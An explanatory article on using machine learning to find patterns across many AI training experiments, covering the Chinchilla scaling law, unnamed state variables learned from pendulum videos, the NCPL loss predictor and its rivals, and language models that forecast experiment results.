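# Patterns that machines find across many AI experiments and people cannot put into words

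## What it means for a finding to have no readable explanation

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence keep records of their experiments, including a neural network's settings, its training data and how well it performed. A large laboratory now holds thousands of these records, more than any one person can read. Software can search them for patterns and use those to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Sometimes the result of the search is a formula that fits on one line. In other cases it is another neural network, which may predict well but consists of millions or billions of numbers and comes with no explanation in words that would let a person make the same predictions. People can use such a network and measure its errors without being able to say what patterns it has learned.

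### One small experiment

Suppose a team trains a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model has 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and is trained on 20 billion tokens. A training run is one complete training, with its settings and recorded results. The run's settings, together called the configuration, include the model size, the amount of data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), the learning rate (how large each change is), the batch size (how much text goes into each change) and perhaps a dozen more.

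The team scores the model by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.58 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 13, taking the geometric mean.

The team then tests whether weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, helps. It trains the same model again without weight decay and gets a loss of 2.61. An experiment that removes or disables one part to see what changes is called an ablation. From this one, the team can conclude that weight decay lowers the loss by 0.03, but only for this configuration, and only if repeating the original run from a different random start changes the loss by less than that.

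After fifty runs, the team thinks it has found a rule that links settings to loss. It fits the rule to forty of the runs and uses it to predict the other ten, the held-out data. The errors on those ten matter most, because a flexible enough rule can reproduce any forty numbers without capturing a general pattern. If the ten held-out models are all larger than the forty, the test is out-of-distribution. This is harder but closer to what laboratories want, because they do small runs mainly to avoid wasting large ones.

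A regularity is a pattern that lets people predict the result of an experiment they have not yet seen. It has a readable explanation if someone can describe it in words, a formula or short code that a person can follow to make the same predictions. An opaque predictor is a learned model that predicts results but comes with no such explanation.

### A regularity that fits on one line

The Chinchilla scaling law is a regularity that people can read. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

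loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable; its fitted value is 1.69. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The imaginary team's model has one billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens. One billion to the power 0.34 is about 1,148, so the size term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.35. Twenty billion to the power 0.28 is about 766, so the data term is 0.54. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 2.58. With twice the computing budget, the team could double the parameters, for a predicted loss of 2.51, or double the tokens, for 2.49. The gap is small, but anyone can check it with a calculator.

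A reader can also derive results from the formula that nobody measured. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Minimizing the loss with C held fixed gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means the two shortfalls, each multiplied by its exponent, must be equal. The best model size therefore grows as C to the power β/(α+β). The two exponents are close to each other, so that power is close to one half, and model and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion by two other methods that do not use the formula.

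Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the advice well outside the range of their fits. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of evaluations. This supports the advice more than it supports the exact formula, which on its own pointed to an even smaller model of about 40 billion parameters.

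The law was readable but still wrong in some details. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the rounding of the published values biases predictions, including the calculation above. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the original team had probably run fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the check from the figure itself and finds an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one, though the advice to scale model and data together still holds. Outsiders could make these checks because the law consists of five numbers with known roles.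 With an opaque predictor, a critic can measure errors on new cases but has no individual terms to dispute.

The formula also predicts less well than its fame suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in computation widens between the runs used for fitting and the runs to predict. According to *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), researchers usually fit the formula to only the run with the lowest loss for each pair of model size and data size. The formula leaves out most of the configuration, including learning rate, batch size and optimizer, so it gives the same prediction for a badly tuned run and a well tuned one with the same model size and data size.

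### Variables without names

An early finding that people could not put into words came from videos of pendulums. A physicist describes a moving system by its state variables, a complete set of quantities with none redundant. For a single pendulum these are usually the angle of the arm and its angular velocity, although kinetic and potential energy would also work. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked whether software could work out from video alone how many state variables a system has and what they are. This is difficult because one small colour frame contains 49,152 numbers but does not show speed, so it is not enough to determine even a pendulum's two variables (*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, the 2021 preprint of the work).

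The method has three steps. First, a network takes in two consecutive frames and outputs the next two, passing all the information through a narrow middle layer. Each moment of film becomes a point in the space of that layer's values. Next, the researchers estimate how many independent directions these points fill from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. In general, the count grows as the distance raised to the number of variables. Finally, a second network compresses the middle-layer values into that many numbers, which are the candidate state variables, and rebuilds the original values from them.

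The best-known test was a double pendulum, one arm hanging from the end of another, which has four state variables (two angles and two angular velocities). Chen and colleagues filmed it 100 times and kept 20 of the videos for testing. They estimated the number of state variables at 4.71 (±0.03), then rounded to 4, the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given 5. The even-number rule is reasonable physics, but it came from the researchers rather than from the software's analysis of the film. Four other standard estimators, applied to the same middle-layer values, gave answers between 3.33 and 5.00.

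Identifying the variables was harder than counting them. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team worked, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but in Chen's words "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each time they restarted the program, they got the same number of variables but different ones. Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, pointed out that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to assign them a meaning.

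The four numbers contained information about the ordinary physical variables, but it was imprecise and mixed together. Chen and colleagues trained a small extra network to convert the numbers back into familiar quantities. It recovered both arm angles with errors of about 10 degrees, and the angular velocities with much larger errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second.

Later work narrowed the mystery further. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the space of such unconstrained variables as "highly disorganized" and gets more coherent ones by requiring smoothness. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, went a step further (Lipson had been on the 2022 team). They penalised variables that jump between one frame and the next, and then had a program search for formulas that would express the new variables in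 terms of the known angles and speeds. For a single pendulum the search returned this for one of the two:

z = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) · sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

where θ is the arm's angle. It is not pretty, but a person can use it. For the double pendulum the mean squared error of the formulas was 0.007, against 0.26 when the same search worked on variables from the 2022 method. For those older variables Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson found no combination of elementary functions that worked. At least some of the unreadability, then, came from the coordinates that one training procedure happened to settle on.

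That is only partly encouraging, because the formula above contains θ, a quantity people already had. The 2022 team also applied its method to YouTube recordings of a lava lamp and a fire. Nobody has a standard list of variables for writing a formula for either, and Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson report no formula error for them. Even the number of variables is doubtful in these cases. *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data* (Huang, 2023) lists the original estimate for the fire as 24.70. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson got 10.39 when they reran the 2022 method as a baseline, and 8.01 with their own method.

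### Four reasons for a missing explanation

A finding can lack a readable explanation because the explanation would be too long, because no word exists for the quantity, because many settings interact and no one knows a short formula for them, or because nobody has tried to explain it. People tend to call all four cases "uninterpretable", but they need different responses.

A finding may have no readable explanation because every complete account of it is too long to read. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) uses a network of 1.7 billion parameters to predict a run's loss from its full configuration. Printing the parameters and the arithmetic that combines them would trivially give a complete written account of the predictor, but reading it at one parameter a second would take 54 years. A shorter account could still exist. A table of a million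 losses that followed the Chinchilla law exactly would also be too long to read, yet one line could replace it. Showing that no short account exists is much harder, and no general procedure can compute the length of a thing's shortest description.

A finding that lacks only a word is a more hopeful case, since people can coin words. In Columbia Engineering's account, Lipson compares the situation to velocity and acceleration. People had always known that things move fast or slowly, but Newton needed these quantities in exact form before he could state his law of motion. A new name is useful only if the quantity turns up again, though. Variables that change each time the program restarts don't meet that condition, and it seems better to look for what the different versions have in common than to name the output of one run.

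A finding can lack a readable explanation even when every quantity has a name and each single effect is easy to state, because the settings interact. Raising weight decay to 0.4 or more clearly hurts a model trained with the optimizer AdamW but helps one trained with Lion, another optimizer. One sentence can describe that interaction, but twelve settings have 66 pairs and 220 triples, and if many of them behave like this, the result is a long list of sentences rather than a rule. Zhang, Wen and Ma state that no simple formula can express how a full configuration determines the loss, and they give this as their reason for using a network. They do not prove it, and elsewhere in the same paper they say more cautiously that finding such a formula is difficult if not impossible. The evidence shows only that no short formula is known.

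Some findings have no readable explanation because nobody has tried to write one. A team trains a predictor, sees low errors on held-out runs, and moves on to the next project. This is probably common, because the predictor is useful as it stands and explaining it is extra work. Outsiders see only good predictions and no explanation, so they can easily mistake this lack of effort for a limit on what people are able to express, such as those due to length, missing words or interaction. Warnings that automated research will drift into "alien science", work that succeeds but that people cannot follow, depend on which of these reasons accounts for the missing explanations.

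In 2022 the pendulum variables looked like quantities without human names, but after researchers changed the training objective and ran a formula search, they had formulas for comparable variables. Anyone who claims that a finding cannot be put into words should therefore be able to say who tried, with what tools, and how the attempts failed. Otherwise, it is safer to say that nobody has put it into words yet.

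Using software to analyse many experiments at once raises three questions. Does it find anything useful that people working by hand would have missed? If what it finds stays inside a network, does anyone gain understanding, or only a good instrument? How could anyone check a finding they cannot read?

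## Predicting a training run from its full configuration

The Chinchilla formula uses only two of a run's settings, so several teams have tried networks that use all of them. One of these, the Neural Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law (NCPL) from Zhang and colleagues, predicts a run's final loss from its configuration before the run starts. NCPL is worth examining in detail because the logs and the network are public, and other researchers have since compared it with simpler methods on the same runs.

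### How NCPL turns settings into a loss

The logs come from two open projects. Marin, a laboratory for building language models, ran an optimizer study on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied the settings of each optimizer widely. StepLaw trained models of 215 million to about 1 billion parameters using only AdamW, and varied only the learning rate and batch size at each model and data size. After cleaning the logs, Zhang and colleagues had 2,549 runs from Marin and 2,581 from StepLaw. They fitted the network to 3,225 of these and kept the rest for testing.

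When cleaning the data, Zhang and colleagues dropped runs that stopped early, runs whose loss climbed during training, and runs that ended with a loss above 4 or more than 0.3 above the best run of the same model and data size. NCPL therefore has no examples of these failures and will presumably predict an ordinary loss for a configuration that would diverge. A team planning an expensive run would especially want to know about such failures.

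Each run becomes a short text with one setting per line. One example describes a StepLaw run with 268 million parameters, 25 billion tokens, a learning rate of 0.000977, a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 960, among other settings. The first line names the project the run came from. That name is the only clue to anything the other lines leave out, including the choice of training text.

Language models normally split a number such as 0.000977 into pieces of text, which obscures its size. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply each number by a fixed factor so that different settings fall in a similar range. A learning rate of 0.000977 becomes 9.77, and the model size becomes 2.68. A small two-layer network then converts each number into a vector like those the language model uses for words. The language model is Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. One added layer converts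 its last internal state into a single number.

That number is a correction to the Chinchilla formula:

predicted loss = Chinchilla(N, D) + f(configuration)

The network f is trained to predict each run's residual, which is the actual loss minus the formula's value for that model size and data size. The residual for the example run is 0.0235, so the run ended slightly worse than the formula predicts. Training reduces the average squared difference between f's output and the residual, so an error of 0.02 counts four times as much as an error of 0.01.

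Zhang and colleagues first train only the number-converting network and the output layer, which start out random, for 20 passes through the data. They then train all the parameters for another 1,000 passes. Training all the parameters from the start could let the random parts disrupt what the language model had already learned from text.

The predictions depend on the readable formula more than the name "neural scaling law" suggests. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network to predict the loss directly, without the formula, its mean absolute error on the larger Marin models rose from 0.0168 to 0.1503. On Marin models within the size range of the training data, it rose only from 0.0109 to 0.0133. So extrapolating from small models to larger ones depends on the five numbers of the Chinchilla law, and the network mostly adjusts for the other settings.

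### Why whole groups of runs have to be held out

NCPL has more than half a million parameters for every run in its training data, so it could fit those runs closely without being able to predict new ones. Even a test on held-out runs can be misleading if those runs closely resemble runs in the training data.

Suppose a project tried learning rates of 0.0010, 0.0014 and 0.0020 on the same model with the same data. A random split could put the middle run in the predictor's test set and the other two in its training set. The predictor could then estimate the middle run's loss well by averaging the other two, without learning how the best learning rate changes with model size. A laboratory planning a new, larger model could not rely on this method because it would have no neighbouring runs to average.

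To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues grouped the runs that shared an optimizer, a model size and a data size, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They also excluded every model above 430 million parameters from the fitting. This gave them 796 in-distribution test runs, with model sizes inside the fitted range, and 1,109 out-of-distribution runs with larger models. The larger models' runs used up to ten times as much computation as any run in the training set.

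Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, measured how much training on similar runs can improve NCPL's forecasts. They retrained NCPL on their own collection of public runs and tested it on other runs, giving it the first 20 percent of each. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that repeats the last observed value. NCPL scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings) and 0.28 when it did not.

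The split by Zhang and colleagues is much better than a random one, but on Marin the training set can still contain AdamW runs at exactly the model and data size of a held-out group of Lion runs, which makes the Lion runs easier to predict. The StepLaw test also has fewer independent cases than the run count implies, since its 694 larger runs come from only 12 combinations of model size and data size. Small differences between methods on those runs are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

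### How large the errors are

The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual final loss. For comparison, doubling the computing budget for the billion-parameter model in the earlier example lowers the predicted loss by 0.07 to 0.09. In one sweep by Zhao and colleagues, the final losses of runs that differed only in their random start had a standard deviation of 0.006.

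XGBoost, in the fourth row, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The last row comes from *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), which used the same split, and the other rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Predictor | Marin, in-distribution | Marin, larger models | StepLaw, in-distribution | StepLaw, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPL, fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |
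| Same network, trained from scratch | 0.0119 | 0.0207 | 0.0090 | 0.0225 |
| Smaller network (135 million parameters), from scratch | 0.0140 | 0.0266 | 0.0082 | 0.0199 |
| XGBoost | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
| One Chinchilla law | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |
| One Chinchilla law per optimizer | 0.0416 | 0.0211 | – | – |
| Law refitted to the training records | 0.0285 | 0.0205 | 0.0234 | 0.0257 |

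On the larger Marin models, NCPL's error is 30 percent below that of the single Chinchilla law and 20 percent below that of separate laws for each optimizer. The advantage looks far bigger on models inside the fitted range, where the single law is off by 0.0566 on Marin and 0.0704 on StepLaw. Much of that gap arises because Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of fitting the law only to the best run for each pair of model size and data size. A law fitted this way predicts the loss a well-tuned run can reach, so it will predict too low a loss for nearly all of the many poorly tuned runs in the test.

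The law is a sensible starting point for the residuals but a weak baseline to compare the network with. Li and Liu fitted the same formula to the training records, with an optional extra term for the learning rate, and cut its in-distribution error by half on Marin and by two thirds on StepLaw. On the larger Marin models, the refitted law has an error of 0.0205. When Li and Liu ran the released version of NCPL on those models, they got 0.0189, a little worse than the published 0.0168. Their result reduces the network's lead over the best readable law to about 8 percent.

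Someone choosing settings needs to know which of several runs will do best. Besides average error, Zhang and colleagues therefore report the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put all runs in the correct order. On the larger Marin models, NCPL reaches 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the laws fitted separately for each optimizer and 0.77 for the single law. A law that contains only model size and data size cannot order two runs that share both. On the larger StepLaw models, where only learning rate and batch size vary at a given size, NCPL and Li and Liu's refitted law both reach 0.98. NCPL's advantage in ordering runs is therefore clearest where the optimizer and many of its settings change together.

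XGBoost, which uses decision trees, is about as accurate as NCPL on StepLaw and takes less than a second to fit on an ordinary processor. But on the larger Marin models, it does worse than every formula in the table. A decision tree sorts cases into bins and gives each bin a fixed value, so it can't continue a trend past the largest model in its data. XGBoost is not especially readable either, because it sums the predictions of many trees.

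Pretraining on text seems to help only on the more varied logs. On Marin, where the inputs include several optimizers and many settings, the fine-tuned network performs better than the same network trained from scratch. On StepLaw, the small network trained from scratch performs best.

### Choosing a learning rate and batch size

A laboratory can use NCPL to tune a run by listing many candidate configurations, predicting the loss of each and picking the lowest. The StepLaw project has a readable way to do the same job for two settings. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) gives its fitted formulas as:

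best learning rate = 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307

best batch size = 0.58 · D^0.571

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, these formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0010 and a batch of about 440,000 tokens. The signs of the exponents show that the best learning rate falls as models get larger and rises with longer training. The batch size doesn't depend on model size. This agrees with an older theory that the useful batch size depends on how noisy the training signal is, and that the noise changes mainly as training goes on.

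Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on the StepLaw combinations they had held out, 5 inside the fitted range and 12 with larger models. The settings that NCPL picked led to losses about as low as those from formulas of this form, so the opaque predictor offered no clear gain for these two settings. However, NCPL does not require anyone to guess the form of the equations, and the same network can tune other settings as well.

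Far outside its training range, for instance at 1.07 billion parameters and 57 billion tokens, NCPL tended to recommend learning rates that were too high. Zhang and colleagues suspect a bias towards the small models in its training data, which work best with higher rates. Under the StepLaw formula, going from 430 million to 1.07 billion parameters with the same data should roughly halve the best learning rate. A power law extends that trend to larger models automatically, but a network has to learn it from the smaller ones.

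Researchers keep adding settings to the readable laws. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) splits the amount of data into the number of training steps and the batch size. The resulting law recovers how the best batch size grows and also covers badly chosen batch sizes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* also includes batch size in its loss model. Both models are still far from covering a full configuration.

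### What queries have shown, and where NCPL breaks

Anyone can see how a setting affects NCPL's predictions by changing that setting and keeping the rest of the configuration fixed, even though nobody can find a rule about weight decay by looking through the network's parameters. Zhang and colleagues varied weight decay this way for models with 520 million parameters, larger than any in NCPL's training set. The network correctly predicted the interaction described earlier, in which strong weight decay hurts AdamW and helps Lion.

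Zhang and colleagues call this interaction "rarely noticed" in their introduction, but they later cite earlier work that had already described it. The effect was also present in the training logs, and Qwen3's pretraining text may well have included papers about Lion. The query is good evidence that NCPL captured a real interaction and carried it over to larger models, but it isn't a discovery. The paper reports no interaction that people first learned about from the network.

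They call the work a proof of concept, mainly because the logs are so narrow. The largest model in the training set has 430 million parameters and the largest test model has 1.2 billion, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. The logs cover only two training datasets. Some AdamW settings hardly vary, and many others take just a few values, so the network has little data for predicting results between those values. In the notes to the released network, OptimizerStudy's *NCPL-intermediate*, the developers write that other settings will likely need at least further fine-tuning.

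Li and Liu's tests support this. They ran the released network on DataDecide, a collection of runs with 25 different recipes for the training text. The recipe accounts for 99 percent of the variation in loss among DataDecide runs of the same size. NCPL has no input for the recipe, so it made the same prediction for every recipe at a given model size. Its average error on the larger models was 0.1247, which is bigger than the gain from doubling the computing budget in the earlier example.

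The original logs also contain no mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network (the "experts") process each token. Li and Liu fine-tuned NCPL on runs of such models, and its error on the larger runs was 0.0595. A formula with a term for how much of the model stays inactive had a lower error, 0.0350. The comparison put NCPL at a disadvantage because Li and Liu kept its original input format, which has no line for the number of experts. A fairer test would add that line and retrain NCPL.

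### Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

Long before NCPL, researchers predicted how training runs would end, usually from their early results, so they could stop weak runs and use the computing time elsewhere. The early methods that Zhao and colleagues list include a Bayesian model from 2014 and a 2015 method that fits standard curve shapes to the first part of a learning curve (the plot of a run's score over time) and extends them. Later work replaced the fixed shapes with neural networks, and some of it predicted only how runs would rank.

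Stopping runs early is risky because learning curves cross, so a ranking by current score can be a poor guide to the final result. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run that is behind now may finish ahead, and that a team can't find this out once it has stopped the run for good.

Since 2023 many learning-curve predictors have been trained on artificial data. LC-PFN is a network trained to continue large numbers of artificial learning curves, so it can extend a real curve in one pass without further fitting. FT-PFN also takes the run's configuration as input, up to a limit of ten settings. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) removed that limit and included diverging curves in the training data. Its network has 1.28 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as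 FT-PFN, and chose settings about equally well on three standard benchmarks.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LC-PFN outperformed NCPL even though it was given only the first fifth of each curve and none of the configuration. LC-PFN scored 0.66 on pretraining runs and 0.55 on fine-tuning runs. NCPL, retrained without the test sweeps, scored 0.43 on pretraining and −0.04 on fine-tuning, which is slightly worse than repeating the last value. The start of a loss curve seems to contain much of the information that a predictor would otherwise have to infer from the configuration.

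Curve extrapolation also has limits. On a subset of the same runs, LC-PFN scored −1.13 with only the first 5 percent of the curve and 0.48 with 20 percent. It scored 0.07 on runs that individual users had uploaded with sparse logs. Neither LC-PFN nor NCPL did better than chance at telling runs about to fail from healthy ones. Simple tools remain competitive. On 129 runs from after the main collection, ExtraTrees, a tree-based method trained on past runs, scored 0.76 against 0.64 for LC-PFN. Even the best smooth curve chosen in hindsight scored only 0.90, because no smooth curve can follow the noise.

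Loss is also only a proxy for performance on tasks, which is what users want, and task scores follow much less regular curves. Some rise steadily with scale, some level off and others fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that forecasts a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean error is 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic formulas. Averaging the token losses into one number, as the Chinchilla law does, discards information that this network can use.

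### Predicting runs without training on them

Predicting a run's loss may not require fine-tuning a language model. Li and Liu's own predictor uses TabPFN, a network that its developers had pretrained on artificial tables. Given a table of old runs with their settings and losses, TabPFN fills in the missing loss for a new run without changing its parameters. As with NCPL, Li and Liu had it predict the residual from a Chinchilla law.

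On the same splits, TabPFN's errors within the fitted range were 0.0080 on Marin and 0.0063 on StepLaw, both lower than NCPL's. On the larger models its errors were 0.0178 and 0.0227, roughly level with NCPL's. In a separate timing test, TabPFN made 1,905 predictions in 1.79 seconds on one graphics processor, whereas Li and Liu estimate that fine-tuning NCPL takes 7 to 24 hours on such a processor. TabPFN never trained on any of these runs, so its parameters contain no stored rule about Lion or weight decay. Any regularity it uses exists only in the combination of the table and a general procedure for filling in tables, so one would have to look for an explanation there.

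Opaque methods did clearly better when many settings varied at once. In a set of 3,737 Marin runs with seven optimizer settings, Li and Liu hid all the results for one combination of model width, batch size and data size, and predicted them from the other 23. TabPFN's average rank correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for XGBoost and 0.82 for a quadratic formula. When predicting results for mixtures of training text, TabPFN had errors 20 to 40 percent below the best published formula with five domains, but a formula was more than twice as accurate with two domains.

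Readable formulas again improved the opaque predictor on larger models. Li and Liu fitted two short formulas for the usual best learning rate and batch size at each scale, and gave TabPFN each configuration's distance from those values. With the same StepLaw records, TabPFN's error on larger models fell from 0.0247 to 0.0161. The configurations it recommended went from 0.35 percent worse than the best available to 0.08 percent worse. Li and Liu had required the formulas to follow a power law in model size, so part of the improvement came from a human assumption.

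Li and Liu also forecast a run that was still in progress, Marin's training of a mixture-of-experts model with about 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. On 25 August 2026, they froze a TabPFN prediction based on four smaller runs and the first five measurements of the large one, which covered 3.84 percent of its training. Over the next 14 measurements, the prediction's average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for the scaling law that Marin had fitted to the same four small runs. But the law was fitted without the five early measurements, and when Li and Liu gave TabPFN only the small runs, its error rose to 0.0788, higher than the law's. They settled the scoring rules after two of the 14 results had arrived, and the run was less than 15 percent complete at the last measurement they scored.

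## Language models that forecast the results of experiments

NCPL cannot account for a change that is not in its list of settings. A language model can read a description of an experiment in ordinary words or program code, and the description can include any change. The model also uses what it learned from papers, code and discussions during training, so it can make a forecast without earlier runs of the same kind.

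An old competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, asks entrants to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. A proposed change to one solution adds a column showing whether the giver's name is known. Anyone who reads that can guess that the score will jump, because a request with a known giver has presumably succeeded. A regression on old runs would have had no basis for predicting this, but Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, forecast an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations. The actual improvement was 2.75.

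Researchers can get such forecasts by prompting a general language model, with or without records of past experiments, or by training a model further on experiments with known results.

### Prompting a general model

The pizza example comes from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which tested five current models on eight Kaggle competitions. For each competition, the researchers started from a middling solution and had three of the models propose changes to it. Half the prompts asked for changes that would raise the score, and half asked for plausible changes that would lower it. Each model also coded the changes it proposed. Of 288 proposals, 269 gave usable results. Each forecaster saw the task, the current code and its score, the proposal and the edited lines of code, and then predicted the new score.

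Bansal and colleagues scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in outcomes explained by a straight-line fit to the forecasts. Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.41 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.38. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored only 0.18 and 0.13. Predicting whether a change would help or hurt was easier. Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82 percent of the ideas and Kimi K3 for 69 percent.

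With an R² of 0.49, picking the idea with the highest forecast would give, on average, 70 percent of the best idea's gain. This share is the square root of R², and it assumes that forecasts and outcomes follow a bell curve. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed case, it forecast that a tenfold stronger penalty on large parameters would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. Each idea was tested only once, for at most 15 minutes, so some of the error is noise in the results. It is also unclear how well these figures apply to training large language models.

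Language models forecast results better when they are given records of past experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research settings. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. In five of the settings, they put between 34 and 536 records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and asked it to forecast the effects of other changes in the same setting. The records raised the average rank correlation between forecasts and results from 0.51 to 0.77. Two ordinary methods did worse with the same records. Averaging the results of the most similar past changes gave 0.56, and ridge regression, a form of linear regression, gave 0.60.

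As with TabPFN, the new information is only in the input. But the language model can also use information from its training about the methods that the records mention, which matters most when the records come from settings other than the one being predicted. Wang and colleagues tested each of five pretraining settings with records only from the other four. The language model's average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, while the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.36.

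In one of these cases, the proposal was a variant of the Muon optimizer for Nanochat, a small open training project. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method forecast that loss would fall by 0.018 bits per byte of text. Instead, it rose by 0.036. The language model had forecast a rise of 0.035, even without records. An expert might also have expected little from the change, since Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon.

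Adding records improved the forecasts more than increasing the model's reasoning effort. In one setting, Wang and colleagues raised reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, and the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping effort at the lowest level and adding records raised it to 0.89. Among the 13 language models they compared, the weakest one with records ranked the changes better than the strongest one without them.

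A language model can help decide which experiment to run next by ranking the candidates, without predicting their scores. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, chose rankings because they had found language models unreliable at forecasting absolute scores. They worked with an automated researcher, an AI agent that repeatedly proposes ideas, runs experiments and analyses the results. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

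Using the language model's forecasts to choose among 15 candidates raised the agent's average score over 20 tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. Running all 15 and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the forecasts achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. When the language model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score reached 0.729. With either method, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had otherwise achieved in 24.

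Whether the forecasts are good depends on what they are compared with. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on four research tasks, given the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between successive scores in that run. Predicting the last score again gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that random variation alone would leave even an ideal forecaster with an error of at least 0.211.

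Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and this floor, which would put their error at about 0.41. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year across models released since GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Frontier models have improved much faster on the benchmark's main measure, which is how much computation a model needs to match a human expert. Their efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. Better forecasts of exact scores therefore seem unlikely to explain most of that progress.

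### Training a model on recorded outcomes

Training on known results made a large difference in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. Each pair came from comparisons within a single paper, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 later pairs that people had checked. A search program also supplied the model with summaries of relevant older papers.

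The fine-tuned system chose correctly for 77 percent of the test pairs. Given the same summaries, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9 percent, and other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, scored about the same. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong, so flipping a coin each time would score about 25 percent. They describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but those models may have had some ability that their sensitivity to order concealed.

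Human experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4 percent). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, gave 27 correct answers. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain.

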